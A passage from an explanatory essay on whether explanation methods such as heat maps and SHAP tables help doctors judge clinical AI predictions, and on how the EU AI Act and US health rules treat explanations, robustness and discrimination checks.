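In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that current explanation methods can't justify individual decisions. A heat map may highlight part of a lung without showing whether the model responded to a shadow, the edge of the heart or something irrelevant. Doctors have to supply the reason themselves, and will probably assume that the model relied on the same feature they would have. The explanation may also be wrong, and doctors have no way to check. Instead of relying on explanations, Ghassemi and colleagues recommend testing models thoroughly on patients from different hospitals. They see explanations mainly as tools for developers and auditors.

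One reply is that a table is more specific than a heat map. If the screen lists "lactate 6.0" as the main reason for a high predicted risk, the doctor knows which value mattered and can check whether the sample was mislabelled. Testing the model on thousands of patients can't reveal an error in one patient's record. This is a good reason to show doctors the important inputs, but they can check those inputs without believing the exact ranking or accepting the prediction because the list looks sensible.

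Explanations may be less safe for auditing than Ghassemi and colleagues suggest. A developer has no reason to deceive itself about its own model, but an outside auditor often depends on the developer for the model, the sample and the coding of the data. The attacks on SHAP and LIME succeed when the auditor depends on the developer in this way.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act classifies most software that guides diagnosis or treatment as high-risk. Article 13 requires providers to make such systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output. Article 14 requires them to design for human oversight, which includes making users aware that people tend to rely too much on machines. Neither article requires feature attributions.

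An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists individually, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of these duties would not apply directly.

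Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attacks, including inputs designed to cause the model to "make a mistake". An attack on the explanation fits this wording poorly, because the prediction stays the same. A regulator could argue that the explanation is part of the system's output, but the Act doesn't set a test for how stable an explanation must be.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. It covers uses the Act lists individually, including emergency triage and eligibility for public healthcare, but it does not cover a system merely because it is a medical device.

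US law gives some developers a reason to offer explanations. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, certain decision-support software is not regulated as a medical device if, among other conditions, health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A convincing explanation could therefore help a developer argue that its product doesn't need review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026.

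Since 1 January 2025, federal certification rules have also required makers of health-record software to give users information about the predictive models they supply, including how developers trained them and tested them for accuracy and fairness. This information describes the model as a whole, not the reasons for one patient's prediction. In December 2025, the health department proposed dropping the requirement.

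Since 1 May 2025, hospitals that receive federal money have had a separate duty to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision-support tools use characteristics such as race, sex or age, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. A hospital that relies on a vendor's SHAP chart for this could miss a characteristic that the tool uses.

In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asks makers of AI-enabled devices to consider security threats such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to evade the model. The draft doesn't set a test for whether an explanation stays the same when someone slightly alters the health record.
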